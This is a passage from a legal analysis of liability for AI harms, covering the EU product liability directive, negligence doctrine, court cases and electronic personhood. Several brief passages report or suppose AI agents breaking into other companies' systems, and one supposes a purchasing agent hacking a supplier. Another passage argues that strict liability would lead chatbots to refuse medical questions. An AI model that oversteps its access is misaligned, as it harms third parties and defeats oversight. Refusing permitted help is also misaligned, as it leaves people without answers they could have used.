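- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

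If the claimant has established a defect, and the harm is typical of such defects, the court must also presume causation.

A further presumption, the most important for AI, applies if a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" even after disclosure, especially because the case is technically complex. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, whereas national law often demands a high degree of probability. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require the claimant to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to understand. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

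Businesses complain that the wording is vague. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on what the presumptions mean. The complaint is fair, since neither "excessive" nor "likely" has a fixed meaning. Victims also have reason to worry, because they must still show that a defect is likely before the presumption applies. If a diagnostic system misses one tumour in fifty even when it works normally, a single missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect.

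Once one victim has proved a defect, later victims may find it easier to do so. Recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice took this approach to pacemakers in 2015. Copies of a program are more alike than any two pacemakers, so one successful claim over a widely used model could support many others.

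### How much of a fault inquiry remains

The tumour example also shows why liability that depends on a defect is less strict than it sounds. Nobody expects a scan to be infallible, so a court needs a benchmark. It might compare the system with a competent radiologist, with rival systems, or with a safer version that the developer could have built. The last comparison raises questions of feasibility and cost, as the American test for design defects does, which makes the inquiry similar to one for negligence. A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so the court must still decide how well the system should have performed.

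Unlike in negligence, careful engineering and compliance with industry practice are no defence if the product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

The development-risk defence brings the law closer to fault-based liability. The manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the firm itself knew. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the Court of Justice's Advocate General gave the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer would not have to know about. The new directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that can still send updates cannot disregard a weakness that researchers discover a year after release.

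How the defence applies to AI may depend on how specifically a court describes the defect. If the court describes the cleaning robot's defect as a tendency to act dangerously in situations that testing did not cover, the defence fails, because everyone in the field knows that learning systems have this tendency. If it instead describes the defect as the particular pattern in the robot's network that made it injure this infant, the defence succeeds because no test could have found that pattern, and the family recovers nothing. Recital 32 supports the broader description. However, the defence in article 11 contains no exception for learning systems, although the Commission's experts recommended one in 2019.

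Article 18 lets a state keep an existing law that denies manufacturers the defence, provided that it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also abolish the defence for specific categories of product if the measure is proportionate and serves a public interest such as health. Before doing so, it must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. A state could therefore remove the defence for household robots to protect the infant's family, but not for all products at once.

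### Injuries, property and lost savings

Victims can claim only for the kinds of damage that article 6 lists. These include death and personal injury, which covers medically recognised harm to mental health. Victims can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law provides it.

Only individuals can claim, though an insurer that has paid an individual can take over the claim. Individuals can recover for damage to their property, except for the defective product itself and things they use exclusively for work. The rule for data is stricter, because any use for work rules out a claim. If a faulty program ruins a laptop that a photographer uses for work and shares with family, and erases the files on it, the photographer can claim for the laptop and the holiday pictures but not for the portfolio. If the files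 can be restored from a backup for free, there is no loss to claim for.

The directive does not cover pure economic loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy. In *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), Sweden's parliament classifies the cost of lost or corrupted data as pure economic loss. On that view, the directive makes one narrow exception to its exclusion of pure economic loss by covering this cost.

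The exclusion has odd results for AI agents. Suppose that in 2027 a German telephone company sells a household agent under its own brand, using a model from an American developer. The agent reads a customer's messages, pays her bills and programs her automatic pill dispenser. It misreads a note from her pharmacy and doubles the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and she faints, falls and breaks her hip.

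The telephone company is liable as a manufacturer because its brand is on the agent, even if someone else wrote the software. If the American model was a defective component, the patient can sue its developer too. The terms of service cannot exclude liability to her. Her medical records and the pharmacy's note make the claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose the agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If no expert can interpret the logs, she need only show that a defect is likely, which should not be difficult because the agent doubled a dose that no doctor had changed. She recovers her medical costs and lost pay and, under German law, compensation for pain.

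A month later the agent misreads another message and transfers a second customer's savings of €40,000 to a fraudulent investment scheme. Even if the defect is the same and easy to prove, he has no claim under the directive because he has lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction between injuries and lost money. He has to rely on his contract or prove fault under national law, and the contract may leave the loss with him. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

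The outcome could change if the savings were in cryptocurrency and the agent deleted the only copy of the key to the customer's digital wallet. The customer could argue that the agent had destroyed private data, and the directive covers all material losses resulting from such destruction. If the agent instead sent the coins to a swindler, the customer would again have suffered pure economic loss.

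The directive excludes pure economic loss, so it will not cover most of the harm caused by the many AI agents that work mainly with money and documents. One reason for the exclusion is that a single error can spread through thousands of accounts, and an insurer would struggle to estimate the total loss.

### Transposition and national differences

Hungary was the first state to transpose the directive, in December 2025. Lithuania followed in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more states had draft legislation by then, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. France had set up a working group but published no draft, and the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October.

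Several states will miss the deadline of 9 December 2026. Sweden's bill, which a parliamentary committee backed on 19 November, would take effect on 1 January 2027. Januschewsky found that Austria had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline. An Austrian injured by new software on 10 December cannot invoke the directive directly against the company that made it, because an untransposed directive imposes no duties on private parties. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. They might well decide that the old Austrian act covers software, but they would find it harder to read the new presumptions into it. The victim could also seek damages from the Austrian state for its delay.

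The laws and drafts also differ in content. The table combines the findings of Reed Smith, Faegre Drinker and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

| State | Development-risk defence | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Kept, with limits for medicines | Broadly follows the directive |
| Germany | Kept, except for genetically engineered products | Draft omits the rule that lets small software makers agree with a larger manufacturer not to reimburse it |
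| Finland | Excluded, as before | Draft drops the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof; courts cannot use fines to enforce orders on how to present evidence |
| Sweden | Kept | Draft also drops "excessive" |
| Denmark | Kept | Distributors must prove that they were not at fault; courts can order companies to compile new documents |
| Netherlands | Kept | Draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm |

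Only some of these differences are clearly lawful. Under the directive, states may choose whether to allow the development-risk defence and whether to compensate pain and suffering, but they may not lower the threshold for presuming a defect. A manufacturer that loses a case in Finland or Sweden may therefore argue that the national wording breaches EU law. Finland will probably be the best place in the Union to bring a claim about an AI system that nobody could have tested adequately, because the developer will have no development-risk defence there and the presumption of a defect may be easier to obtain.

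### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

The AI Liability Directive would have covered some of the cases that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to any harm that national fault law compensates, and to deployers as well as developers. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but they would have had help obtaining evidence and linking the fault to what the AI system did.

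A job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's screening program, for example, has no injury or damaged property and so cannot claim compensation under the 2024 directive. Under the 2022 proposal, a court could have ordered the developer or the employer to disclose evidence about the program, because the AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The court would have presumed that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care.

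The applicant would then have had to establish a breach of a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as the duty to use suitable training data; a reasonable likelihood that the breach had influenced the program's output; and damage resulting from that output. If they succeeded, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output, which is the hardest step to prove when a system is opaque. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption, or avoided it by showing that the applicant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if a court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

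The proposal would have left large differences between countries because it did not change which losses national law compensates. Someone who lost only money might have benefited under the French code's broad wording, but would often have had no claim in Germany.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the Union more competitive. The decision did not divide politicians neatly by party. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed it.

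The division was sharper when the Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another Socialist, Brando Benifei of Italy, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many firms contribute to one system. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, where the manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

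Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the Socialists and Greens were on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation. She had led the Parliament's work on the omnibus, which reduced the AI Act's requirements and delayed a core part of them. She thinks the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. One can add that the Act is meant to prevent harm before anyone needs compensation, and that a breach of its safety rules can give an injured person a presumption of defect under the 2024 directive. It would also be sensible to see how that directive works before adding to it.

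The centre-right has a good case on physical injuries. The 2024 directive already treats AI developers much like the makers of phone chargers, as in van Sparrentak's comparison. The AI Act does much less for victims of other kinds of harm. Regulators can fine a company under the Act, but it gives victims no right to damages, so the rejected applicant and the man who lost his savings would receive none of the money. The omnibus also weakens the link between the two laws, because nobody can rely on the breach of a duty that does not yet apply.

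Stanciuc reports that the Socialists and Greens want AI firms to be liable for harm in the way that manufacturers are. Reviving the withdrawn 2022 text would not give them all they want either, because it would have kept the requirement of fault. It would have helped the rejected applicant, but an employer and a developer that had both taken reasonable care would still have owed no compensation.

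## The case for negligence developed by courts

Supporters of negligence think that damages exist to correct carelessness, and that a careful firm should not have to insure the public against every accident. They also value how general the rule is. Anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of injury must take reasonable care, whatever the technology, so a legislature does not have to maintain a list of dangerous machines. Judges work out what reasonable care means from real accidents, with evidence from both sides, and can change a rule if a later case shows that it works badly.

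Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts adapted tort law to the car and later to the internet without replacing it, and sees no reason why they could not do the same for AI. The car is a less helpful example than it looks, because France and Germany did replace fault liability for most traffic victims. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that judges have already dealt with the problems of causation that AI raises in other kinds of cases. In malpractice cases, for instance, it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient, and courts have ways of handling that. Herbosch concludes that tort law needs refining for AI agents but not an overhaul.

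### Benefits that developers do not capture

The hardest argument for supporters of strict liability to answer is that it could harm people who never appear in court. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, after which the patient dies. If the developer had to pay in every such case, it would have good reason to make the chatbot refuse medical questions, and patients who would have benefited from correct answers would go without them. The developer earns only a small part of what a correct diagnosis is worth, but under strict liability it would bear the whole cost of a wrong one. A court applying negligence can weigh the benefit of correct answers when it decides whether offering diagnoses was reasonable.

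Some supporters of strict liability, including the economist Steven Shavell, reply that the government could subsidise activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer could accept a general subsidy and still make its model refuse any question that might lead to a claim. Only a subsidy tied to particular kinds of answer would change that, and running one would take a great deal of expertise.

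This argument is convincing for chatbots, but less so for the cleaning robot that injured an infant. The robot's makers can charge buyers most of what it is worth to them, and the argument does not explain why the infant's family should bear the loss when other people get the benefit. Ramakrishnan focuses on preventing harm and preserving benefits, and mostly leaves aside what is fair between the victim and the firm.

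A broad strict liability rule also has difficulty with misuse. A model might teach a beginner to program so well that the beginner can break into a digital wallet and empty it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable merely because the lessons were good. A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but it would then have to distinguish between attacking a power grid unaided, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, which a court would weigh in a negligence case anyway.

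Negligence also applies to conduct that product liability tends to miss because nobody has bought a product. A developer might be careless in how it stores a model's weights, allowing thieves to copy them, or in how it runs a dangerous model inside the company.

The British Columbia Law Institute's committee favoured negligence for similar reasons. Its experts in computing, engineering, medicine and law spent two years on the question, according to Blue's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024). They rejected the views that strict liability is the only solution and that AI needs an entirely new law of torts. They wanted to balance the risk of harm against the benefits of innovation, and to keep tort law's basic concepts while adapting them.

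Blue's examples suggest why one strict rule for all AI would be hard to design. They include the fatal accident in Tempe, a hotline chatbot that gave dangerous dietary advice to people with eating disorders, and a program whose unreliable scores led to teachers losing their jobs.

### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been on board was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

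An example from Ramakrishnan's discussion of insolvency shows how the formula would apply to a developer. Without a safety programme, the developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion, so the expected harm is $4 billion. The developer can choose one of three programmes.

| Safety programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost over the previous option | Extra reduction in expected harm |
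|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

A developer that stopped at the advanced programme would be negligent, because it would have saved $150 million by exposing other people to $800 million of expected harm. The comprehensive programme leaves $200 million of expected harm, but the developer could reasonably decline to remove that remaining risk if doing so would cost $300 million. If the catastrophe then happened, the victims would recover nothing in negligence for their $200 billion of losses.

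Courts can seldom quantify these factors, as Hand himself acknowledged two years later. Harbour masters knew roughly how often barges broke loose, but nobody has comparable records for an AI model released last month. English judges weigh much the same factors without using the formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball outside her house, mainly because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years.

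The formula still helps the parties decide what to argue about. A claimant can name a test that the developer skipped, show what it would have cost and ask an expert how often it catches this kind of failure. The burden of a precaution can also include lost benefits. If the only way to prevent rare wrong diagnoses is to stop the chatbot from answering medical questions, the court can count the diagnoses that patients would no longer receive.

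### Who owes a duty of care

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 is the most detailed application of negligence to AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". This definition does not depend on any particular technique, so it should still apply to later generations of models. The taskforce thinks autonomy creates legal uncertainty because outputs do not follow predictably from inputs, the system's reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the result.

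The taskforce concludes that English law can handle most harm caused by AI without a special liability regime. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms in a supply chain and negligence to govern most other claims. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team had avoided saying what the law should be. The taskforce's statement therefore supports the view that courts can apply negligence to AI, but it offers little help in deciding whether negligence is better than strict liability.

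In assessing duty of care, the taskforce distinguishes between firms by how much they know about the eventual use. A radiologist owes patients a duty whether or not software helps to read the scans. The software's developer may also owe them one. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, this would depend on whether the developer knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, go unnoticed by the radiologist and cause harm. A developer that has been sending out safety updates is more likely to have assumed a duty. If it stopped sending them, a court could still find that it had a duty and had breached it, and more people would be hurt.

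The taskforce is much more lenient towards developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms adapt. It thinks these developers are unlikely to be liable for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because the models have so many possible uses. If a hospital used a general chatbot to read scans and nobody had tested it for that purpose, the hospital would be the more likely defendant.

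This protection may shrink as developers advertise more uses. OpenAI, for example, offers a version of ChatGPT for questions about health, so it would struggle to argue that medical use was unforeseeable. For now, A&O Shearman warns that the makers of specialised applications are in a "squeezed middle", where they may be liable to victims but unable to pass the cost on to the foundation model's developer.

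Developers have even more protection if someone deliberately misuses their system. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage. A manufacturer also loses control of a knife once it is sold, while the developer of a cloud-based model can see suspicious requests and block the account.

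A patient can avoid some of these problems by relying on a hospital's non-delegable duty, and the hospital can then ask a court to make the tool's developer contribute to the damages. Such duties are rare, but *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) mentions prisons, care homes and schools as other settings where they may arise.

The case for negligence is weakest when the harm is financial loss or emotional distress. Courts in England and the United States usually recognise a duty to avoid causing pure economic loss only in special circumstances, such as when the defendant assumed responsibility for the claimant's finances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer could sue a human fraudster for deceit, but the AI agent is not a person, and existing American law would often impose no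 duty on the developer. A developer may also owe no duty to a teenager who suffers severe distress after a chatbot behaves in a sexualised way.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. The proposal is sensible, and judges could adopt it without legislation. But it would be a considerable change, and the claim that negligence fits any technology partly depends on judges making such changes.

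### Professional standards and the failure to use AI

English courts use the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 medical case, to decide whether a professional was careless. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the decision. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that *Bolam* will remain central to claims about AI in medicine. The taskforce thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they use a new tool without checking that it suits the task, do not understand it well enough, or fail to supervise its output.

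The taskforce also thinks that professionals may be negligent for not using AI. If a system is good at finding tumours, a radiologist who misses one may have to justify not using the system. A&O Shearman objects that professionals should normally be free to choose their tools, and expects liability mainly where the tool would have made a major difference.

The taskforce's view has a famous American precedent. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because the crews had no working radios and missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. An English radiologist who avoids the tool has more protection than those owners, since most colleagues may reasonably be avoiding it too. That protection will weaken if the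 evidence for the tool becomes so strong that refusing to use it no longer makes sense.

The standard can therefore rise without a new statute, which is one of the main attractions of negligence. It can also place conflicting demands on professionals. Clyde & Co notes that blaming a doctor for not using AI is hard to reconcile with the requirement of human oversight, particularly if the system is more accurate than the doctor. A radiologist may face a claim for wrongly overruling such a system or for accepting its mistake. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult chatbots record why they used the tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer.

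If the radiologist reasonably relied on the tool and it was wrong, the claim against the radiologist fails. A patient who is not owed a non-delegable duty must then sue the developer and prove that it was careless, which may be expensive even if the failure was flagrant.

Ramakrishnan suggests extending an old doctrine to these cases. Since 1863, when a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, judges have let juries infer carelessness from some accidents that do not normally happen when people are careful. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, a jury could likewise infer that its developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care. Under either version, the family of the infant injured by the cleaning robot could bring their case to trial, but the makers could win by showing that they had tested the robot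 thoroughly.

### Knowing that a system will misbehave, but not how

Rachum-Twaig asks how liability can work when a robot's actions are "almost inherently unforeseeable". Developers know that a learning system will sometimes do things they did not intend, but they usually cannot predict which. Foreseeability matters at two points in a negligence claim, and this partial knowledge has a different effect at each.

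The first point is breach. A developer that knows its system may cause harm in ways it cannot predict should take general precautions, such as testing the system in unfamiliar situations, limiting what it may do without approval, monitoring it after release and keeping the ability to switch it off. Not knowing which failure would occur does not excuse a developer that omits these steps. But a developer that takes all of them is not negligent merely because it knows that some accident will happen. The family would then have to argue that a careful firm would not have released the robot at all.

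The second point is remoteness, the rule that a defendant is not liable for consequences too far removed from the carelessness. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that the boy could recover damages. On this reasoning, a developer that carelessly releases a household robot is liable if the robot knocks a child over, even if nobody could have foreseen how the software would cause the accident.

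A year later, in *Doughty v Turner* (1964), the Court of Appeal was less generous to the claimant. A worker had knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a colleague. The court held that an eruption was a different kind of accident from a foreseeable splash, so the colleague lost. The two cases are hard to reconcile, and a judge dealing with AI could follow either, depending on how broadly they described the accident. The development-risk defence in the European directive raises the same problem of description.

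The taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what counts as a kind of act. If a firm's AI purchasing agent orders too much paper, that is clearly foreseeable. If the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to look up prices, the developer might have had a defence a few years ago, but that defence would be much weaker now because several AI companies disclosed break-ins by their systems in 2026. Each published incident therefore adds to what a developer can foresee, even if it doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

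### Causation when nobody can explain the system

The claimant must also show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. Lawyers can sometimes test this by rerunning the software, which they can't do with a car accident. The taskforce mentions simulations that compare a system's behaviour with different inputs or safeguards. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 40 of 100 runs without a filter and in two of 100 runs with it, the missing filter probably caused the harm. Such a test needs the same version of the model and a record of the conversation. If the defendant failed to keep them, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

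English judges can also apply two exceptions to the usual test. The first is material contribution to damage, which the taskforce illustrates with two waste plants, one run by human employees and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a harmful threshold. Under a strict test, both might escape liability because neither discharge would have been enough alone. A court can instead hold both liable for contributing to the damage.

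The second exception comes from *Fairchild* (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and the workers later developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Scientists could not establish which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that proving each employer had materially increased the risk was enough to prove causation. Courts have not applied the exception outside personal injury, so it might help a patient whose scan several AI tools misread, but probably not a company that lost money.

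Both exceptions apply only to careless defendants. The waste plants and the employers had all breached their duties, and the only doubt was whose breach caused the harm. If every firm behind an AI system was careful, relaxing the causation requirement does not help the victim. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the gap in causation was more theoretical than real, though he added that certainty might have to wait for court cases. The taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further.

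### Two early cases

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, because the airline did not give such refunds after travel, as another page on its website explained. Air Canada refused to pay the difference, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

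In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that passengers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. He awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

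The decision is final but binds no other court. It shows how easily negligence can deal with a simple AI failure. Moffatt had a screenshot of the error and a direct relationship with the airline, so neither opacity nor pure economic loss was an obstacle. The decision also shows how strict negligence can be in practice. The airline provided no information about how it had tested the chatbot, and Rivers did not examine the testing, relying instead on the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. The UK taskforce would probably reach the same result, since it thinks a company is likely to be responsible for a chatbot presented as speaking for the company.

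*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google for negligence and on other grounds. The defendants argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed.

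Ramakrishnan sees the ruling as some evidence that victims of flagrant failures will be able to bring their claims before a jury. But the judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so a jury is unlikely to decide those questions.

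### Precedent that comes late or never

The most serious objection to relying on courts, which *Garcia* supports, is that they set a precedent only after somebody has been hurt, and set none if the defendant settles first. The taskforce acknowledges that no English court appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet. Until courts do, developers must guess what care the law requires, and supporters of strict liability want a statute to remove that uncertainty.

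Lawyers and professional bodies can help clarify how negligence applies to AI before courts rule on it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has published guidance on AI that is likely to influence how courts judge its members. A surveyor who ignores it risks being found negligent even if no court has previously ruled on the subject.

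Lawsuits can also be useful without a final judgment. A claimant in negligence has to find out what the developer did wrong, and may make it public. Families suing OpenAI, for instance, have alleged that it compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that bad publicity from litigation deters companies more than the damages do, and evidence that private lawsuits have helped to trigger car recalls. However, an allegation in a complaint is unproven, and a settlement can prevent the public from seeing the documents needed to test it.

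These answers are fairly good for common harms, because thousands of people will receive bad advice from chatbots and some will refuse to settle, which gives courts cases to decide. The answers are poor for rare disasters, where the first precedent would come only after the damage. Ramakrishnan accepts this and wants regulators to check the most advanced models in advance, with negligence as a backstop.

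Settlements may also distort the precedents that do emerge. The American law professor Marc Galanter explained in 1974 that a company expecting many similar claims can settle the ones it is likely to lose and fight the ones it is likely to win. A bereaved parent has only one case and usually needs the money. If AI developers behave this way, the courts' rules will come disproportionately from weak claims and may require less care than a representative set of accidents would justify.

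## Electronic personhood and its rejection

Under both strict liability and negligence, a human being or a company pays for the harm. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist in the European Parliament, raised the possibility that the machine might pay instead. A legislature would first have to make the machine a legal person, able to own property, owe debts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies already have this status. Delvaux called the robots that might receive it "electronic persons".

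### What the Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots in January 2015, and Delvaux drafted its report. Her draft of 31 May 2016, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), covers machines from drones to surgical robots, and its main proposals on liability were conventional. Robots would generally come under strict liability, so a victim would have to prove only the damage and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. Compulsory insurance would pay for the damage, and a fund would help victims not covered by insurance.

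Electronic personhood was the last of six options that Delvaux wanted the Commission to study before proposing legislation. The other five concerned insurance, compensation funds, limited liability and a register of robots. Journalists were most interested in electronic personhood, and in June 2016 Reuters reported on a plan to turn Europe's robots into electronic persons.

The committee approved an amended report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. In the European Parliament's press release, *Robots* (2017), Delvaux said she wanted robots to remain "in the service of humans". On 16 February, the full Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), that is more cautious than her draft in several places.

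| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Strict liability | The Commission should choose between strict liability and liability for whoever can best manage the risk |
| Robots that can learn | The more a robot can learn, the less other parties are responsible | The more a robot can learn, the more its trainer is responsible |
| Purpose of the fund | Compensation, but also holding the robot's investments, donations and pay | Compensation |
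| Electronic persons | Would have "specific rights and obligations", including paying for damage | Would pay for damage; an option only "in the long run" |
| Responsibility today | No general statement | Lies with a human, "at least at the present stage" |

The change to the rule on learning robots matters most. The draft would have reduced the responsibility of owners and makers as robots became more autonomous, and an electronic person could have taken on the rest. The resolution assigns that responsibility to the robot's trainer. Some of the editing was hasty. Delvaux had written that the fund should "not only" compensate victims but also hold the robot's own money. Members deleted the second half of the sentence but kept "not only", so the adopted clause is incomplete.

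The resolution was not a bill but a request to the Commission to propose legislation, which the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explains. Paragraph 59 asks the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" its options, and electronic personhood is point (f). An annex sets out what the Parliament wanted in the new directive, including a register, compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic persons.

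Members of the European Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017, in Polish). The press release issued that afternoon, the European Parliament's *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017, in Estonian), has the same figures. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a page in the legislative observatory, its public database of EU procedures, mistakenly gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The 451 votes came from a separate ballot on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about strict liability.

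Gènéthique's *Delvaux report adopted* gives a third result, 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions. This was the vote on two identical amendments to delete paragraph 59(f), the personhood paragraph, with the 313 voting to keep it. According to Parltrack, a site that archives the Parliament's votes, German Socialists voted 21 to 2 to keep the paragraph, while German members of the main centre-right group voted 16 to 12 to delete it. A formal request to the Commission needs a majority of all members, which was then 376. The resolution exceeded that by only 20 votes, and electronic personhood on its own would probably have fallen short.

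### How a claim against a robot would work

Neither document describes a complete procedure, but their options can be combined into one. Suppose the makers of the cleaning robot that injured an infant had registered it as an electronic person. Before selling it, they would obtain a registration number and pay into a fund, either once or in instalments over the robot's life. Anyone could use the number to look up who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damaged property. The infant's parents would sue the robot, and the fund would pay if they won. A human would have to receive the claim and instruct a lawyer on the robot's behalf.

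Delvaux's draft let the fund limit claims for property damage, but not claims for injury. If the fund held €500,000 and the infant needed care costing €2 million, somebody would have to pay the other €1.5 million, but the draft does not specify who.

Personhood would supply a defendant, but a legislature would also have to choose between strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the parents would only have to prove that the robot had caused the injury. Under negligence, the court would have to decide how a careful robot would have behaved, which is the comparison that Abbott proposed and the British Columbia Law Institute's committee thought unworkable.

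Many of the systems that worry lawyers in 2026 would not have qualified, because the resolution's list of features of a "smart robot" includes "at least a minor physical support", which chatbots and software agents lack. The Commission could have chosen a wider definition, since the Parliament asked it only to take the list into account.

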